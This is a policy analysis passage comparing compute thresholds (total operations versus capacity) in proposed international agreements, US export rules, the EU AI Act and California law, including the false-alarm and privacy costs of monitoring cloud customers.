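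Several proposals for international agreements set thresholds for both total operations and speed. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, three do this. A fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, limits only total operations, and the other four set no thresholds. Miotti's proposal would require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 operations or 10^17 operations per second. Aguirre's uses the same total but a speed ten times higher.

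Dividing the total by the speed limit gives the time a cluster running at that limit needs to reach the total. At Aguirre's limit of 10^18 operations per second, a cluster reaches 10^25 operations in 116 days, so the total matters for any developer willing to train for four months or more. At Miotti's limit, the same amount takes more than three years, so the total adds little to the speed limit. Miotti's stricter limit would also cover many ordinary customers, since about 100 H100s at peak speed reach 10^17 operations per second. Combining a limit of 12 million TPP with a total of 10^25 would fall between the two in capacity, but a cluster at that limit would take 386 days to reach the total at 40% utilisation.

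Seferis and Fist's method also pairs a total with a rate. It requires the most information of these methods, but it is the only one that tries to combine shares across providers without waiting for the developer to declare the model.

### False alarms and privacy

A second limit adds relatively few customers, because most steady customers above one limit are also above the other. A company exceeds the capacity limit if it rents 758 H100s all year, for about $20 million, and exceeds the limit on the 12-month total if it rents 800, for about $21 million. The additional alarms come from customers who rent many chips for a short time, and from medium-sized customers if the window is longer than a year.

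A minimum total of operations can exempt short rentals from checks. If exceeding 12 million TPP triggered a check only after the customer had used 10^24 operations at that provider, a university that rented 3,000 H100s for a week would not be checked, because it would use about 7 × 10^23. The exemption would not help an evader in a 100-day run, who would need 101 providers to keep every share below 10^24, compared with 39 to stay within the capacity limit.

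The number of alarms also depends on which customers a limit covers. According to ChinaTalk, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects its new rule to produce about a hundred more licence applications a year. That number is manageable because the rule's capacity limit covers only companies from restricted countries. Applying the same limit to all customers could produce hundreds or thousands of applications, most of them harmless.

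The limits differ in how much they reveal about customers. A capacity limit requires an operator to know how many chips a customer can use today. An accumulated total requires it to keep months of history, and adding up several providers requires a common identifier for each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the computing that cloud providers supply as moderately effective and "relatively invasive", and ordinary customer checks as not invasive. They suggest that accredited private auditors could do this work, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security has too few staff and outdated technology.

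A regulator could limit the intrusion by collecting only two numbers a month for each large customer, broken down by type of chip: the highest capacity it held and the chip-hours it used. Over an 18-month window, this makes 36 numbers per provider, with nothing about code, data or individual jobs. These numbers would be enough to apply both limits and to add up totals by ultimate parent. They would not show whether a customer used two providers at the same time or one after the other within a month, so the regulator might overestimate their combined capacity and would have to ask for dates. The numbers are also commercially sensitive. Anthropic already worries about what a single supplier can see, and a leak from a central database would reveal far more.

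### Where the rules differ

All of these approaches depend on knowing who the customer is, and they differ mainly because they have different aims. The US remote-access rule is meant to restrict computing for running models as well as for training them. Capacity suits that purpose, since a company serving a chatbot needs chips every day and can't make up for a shortage by waiting a year. The EU and California want to identify individual models that may be dangerous. The accumulated total is the better unit for that, since training a model slowly doesn't make it safer.

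Under the US rule, a Chinese company can obtain more computing by adding unlinked foreign operators, each within the limits for a single site, whereas adding suppliers does not lower a model's total compute under the EU AI Act.
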